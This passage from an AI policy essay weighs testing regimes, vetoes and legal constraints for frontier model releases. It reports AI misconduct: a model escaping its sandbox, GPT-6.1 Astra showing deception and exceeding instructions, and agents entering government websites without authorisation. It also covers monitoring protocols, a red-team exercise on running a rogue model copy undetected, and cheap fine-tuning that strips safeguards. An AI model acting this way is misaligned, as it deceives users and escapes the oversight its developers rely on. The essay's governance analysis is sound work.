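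A model can also change after its test, as developers retrain it, connect it to new tools and let it work with other models. Under the California, New York and EU rules, the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to report, and Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes can add up. Suppose a developer reports only updates that raise a model's score on a hacking test by at least five points. Twenty updates of one point each could take the score from 30% to 50%, past a warning threshold of 40%, without any report. A regulator can close this gap by making developers compare each version with the last one that outsiders tested, instead of with the version before it.

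Customers also change models after release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites research in which a little extra training removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. With open-weight models, the developer cannot see this happening. Khan points out that incident reporting, a standard part of most AI bills, relies on the developer being able to observe how people use its model.

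### Checking during training and inside the company

METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before a company's staff use a model widely, and forecasting those abilities before training starts. Training is hard to undo because a company that stops using a model still has the model's files, which someone could steal.

OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.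 The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these will eventually become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Still, if developers have to explain in writing why a training run is safe, inspectors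 can check their reasoning.

A pass mark would work badly during training, because a half-trained model's abilities are still changing. It is more useful for inspectors to check whether the sandbox contains the model, whether the monitors work and who can copy the model's files. Evaluators working inside the company can do this well. Wiblin (2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks at Anthropic, as part of a METR project, imagining being an evil Claude and looking for ways to run a rogue copy of the model undetected. Such an exercise finds weaknesses in the company that no test of the model would show.

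Audits at fixed intervals cost less and are easier to plan, but systems can change a lot between them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February. They describe quarterly reports on such systems as "periodic snapshots of moving targets". Officials can still learn from regular reports which models exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers report their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. An inspector with this information could decide which models to inspect before the next audit.

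### Monitoring after release

Millions of users will try things that testers never thought of, so any sensible scheme includes monitoring after release. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few vetted customers. This works best when the model runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can then spot misuse, add a filter or withdraw the model.

Monitoring AI models after release, like monitoring medical devices, works better for mistakes a company can correct, such as bad tax advice, than for disasters. If a model's weights are open, its developer may get no warning of a problem.

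### Rules for the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a bigger change, which is to regulate large AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks. They think frontier AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals, because a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly, while a drug company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

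Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Spending is easier to measure than training compute, because it is unclear, for example, whether compute should include failed runs or the computing used to create training data. A compute threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047.

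Company rules can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies. Or it might connect a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of dangerous biology to a weaker model that has it. The two could each pass their own tests and still be dangerous together.

But a spending threshold leaves out small companies, and even a well-run company can build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models have a place in a broader scheme. The two approaches can be combined fairly easily. Company rules would govern security, internal use and record-keeping all year round, and a model test would inform the decision to release.

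### Why release still matters

METR's essay criticises the focus on testing before release but concludes that such testing is probably necessary. Release expands the group who can try to misuse a model from a few thousand employees at most to anyone with an account, including people the company would never hire. Testing before release can still prevent criminals from using the model for cyberattacks, or knowledge about weapons from spreading widely.

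For open-weight models, release is the last chance to prevent these harms. A rule that applies at release is also easy to enforce, because product launches are public, whereas people can disagree about when internal use becomes "extensive".

The best time for a check depends on the danger. Theft and loss of control call for checks during training and before wide internal use. Misuse by the public calls for a thorough test shortly before release, with new tests when the model or its tools change substantially. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law partly covers both. It proposes a government evaluation before release, thresholds for re-evaluating later versions, and periodic outside assessments that would look at internal use.

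### What can follow a failed test

A failed test doesn't have to keep a model off the market. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking meant the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI added them and began the release two days after announcing the rating. But if a model deceives its users, a filter may not catch the deception, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

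A law could attach any of these consequences to a failure:

| Consequence | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | The public sees the result and the developer decides what to do | Bystanders can't protect themselves by avoiding the product |
| Duty to fix | The developer corrects the fault and tests again | Nobody may know how to correct it |
| Delay | The developer waits for a set period | The period can end with the fault still there |
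| Refusal of a licence | The model stays off the market until it meets the standard | A poor test can block a good model |
| Emergency order | Officials stop or withdraw the model at once | Officials may act on weak evidence, and can't recall copied files |
| Court order | A judge stops the release after hearing the evidence | Courts are slow and have few technical experts |
| Liability | The developer pays for harm afterwards | Money can't undo a catastrophe and may run out |

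Publishing the failure may be enough when customers bear the risk and can buy something else. Requiring the developer to fix the model makes sense when the fault is specific and has a known remedy, as when the early GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade DNA screening. Refusing a licence makes most sense when the harms are severe, hard to reverse and likely to fall on people who never chose the product.

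Liability can support any of the other consequences, but the law has to say what counts as carelessness. OpenAI's blueprint would hold companies accountable for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors" (general protection from lawsuits). Khan notes that the blueprint does not set a standard of care or say how far following the rules would protect a developer in court. If a pass gave complete protection, developers would have little reason to look for dangers outside the official test. The law could avoid this by treating a pass as evidence of reasonable care that a court could weigh against other evidence.

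### Who has to prove what, and by when

Many tests will end without a clear answer, so who bears the burden of proof may decide more cases than where the pass mark is set. An inconclusive test keeps a model off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe enough, but the model can be released if the government has to show that it is dangerous. Placing the whole burden on the developer is hard to justify for everyday mistakes, since no company can prove that a general-purpose model will never make one.

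The size of the possible harm is a better guide. Suppose that a month's delay costs a developer and its customers $500 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a disaster is greater than $500 million divided by the disaster's cost. That chance would have to exceed 50% for a $1 billion disaster, but only 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for a $1 trillion disaster. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, and a delay prevents nothing unless someone uses the time to find and fix the problem. But the calculation shows why a legislator might put the burden on the developer for engineered pandemics and on the government for most other things.

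A deadline for the evaluator can relieve the developer of the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan, who went through the blueprint clause by clause, concludes that "mandatory" testing here comes close to "advisory". She sees some value in not letting a single government censor decide whether a company can release a model, but thinks that removing the only hard stop meaningfully reduces safety.

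Five developers might submit models on the same day to an agency with one team, which needs 30 days to evaluate each model. If permission is automatic after 30 days, the team finishes one evaluation and the other four models are released without one. With no deadline, the last developer waits 150 days. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, but an extra 30 days would let the team finish only one more evaluation, and the law would still have to specify what happens to the other three models. An extension can give the agency time to finish a difficult evaluation, but a permanent shortage of testers can be fixed only by adding more.

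If time runs out before the test is finished, a reasonable middle course for models that run on the developer's computers is to allow release to vetted customers, with full release after the test. Open weights would have to wait for the test, since nobody can restrict a file that is already public. The time limit should also pause whenever the agency is waiting for documents or access, because otherwise a developer could gain permission by responding slowly.

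### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after a Wall Street Journal report earlier that day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. An Associated Press report published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

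This is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a commercially important release after a bad test result. OpenAI held the model back because of those findings although no American law required it to, so a government veto might have added nothing in this case.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the update is weaker evidence that a veto is unnecessary. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost less by shelving an update than it would have by giving up its only leading product. It was also under unusual pressure. According to NPR, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. OpenAI might have made the same decision without this pressure, but outsiders cannot know, because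 it did not say what score would have been good enough.

A company's own standard does not bind its competitors, and the company can also loosen it. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI's updated safety framework allowed it to "adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be a sensible response to competition, but it means OpenAI could weaken its standard just when a rival was behaving recklessly.

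Three weeks before OpenAI shelved the model, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national requirements, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint would still leave the final decision on release to the developer, whereas Amodei would let the government block a release.

### The case against a veto

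A veto could keep useful products from people who need them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders fix important systems before attackers have similar tools. A long delay would use up part of that period. Supporters of a veto can answer that security teams could have early access while the public waits, as the June executive order allows. But small companies and volunteer software projects may not be given that access.

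Politicians could also abuse the power, for instance by demanding changes to a model's political answers. This risk is serious, and the events of June 2026 give little reason to think otherwise, but they happened without a licensing law. A statute could let officials act only on the dangers it names, require them to give written reasons and let the developer challenge their decisions quickly in court. It would restrain an administration only if the courts enforced those limits and the law also prevented officials from applying pressure by other means, such as export controls.

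Lehane warns against driving innovation overseas and expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep approaching today's frontier. A short, predictable wait should do limited damage to an American developer's lead. If every model comes out 30 days late but work on the next one continues, the developer stays 30 days behind its old schedule instead of falling further behind with each release. Blocking a release outright would do far more damage, and it would achieve little if a foreign company had already published an equally dangerous model. A regulator should therefore consider what is already available before blocking a model.

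Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applies only once a model shows dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A veto could have the same effect. OpenAI found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra because it looked for it, and a company that feared a ban might look less hard. Requiring outside tests of every frontier model, whatever the developer has found, would reduce this problem, as would penalizing developers more heavily for hiding a result than for reporting one.

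### Free speech and due process in American law

The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring a state board to approve films before cinemas showed them. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period and get a prompt ruling from a court. If judges applied the same rules to AI models, a law that made developers prove safety, or gave officials unlimited time to decide, would be at risk of being struck down.

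It is unsettled whether a government veto over a model's release would violate the US Constitution's protection of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a website that posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. Supporters of a veto would rely on that distinction, since a model that breaks into computers does more than express something. Their case would be stronger against a paid service than against a researcher who publishes model weights. It would be very weak if the test covered political opinions, as China's does.

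A restraint may not last, even when the danger is grave. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to stop dangerous mining at once because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An emergency order against an AI model could likewise take effect before a prompt hearing. In ordinary cases, the government would normally have to hold the hearing before refusing a licence, and a developer can't argue its case properly if the test's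 method and pass mark are secret.

Fair procedure also takes time. Khan points out that administrative law generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision before it changes a binding requirement. That could make it hard to replace an outdated AI test within weeks. An agency could use the full process to set the harm being tested for, the scoring method and the pass mark, then change the individual questions more freely. A company might still sue if new questions made the test much harder, so the original rule should explain how the agency will keep the difficulty comparable.
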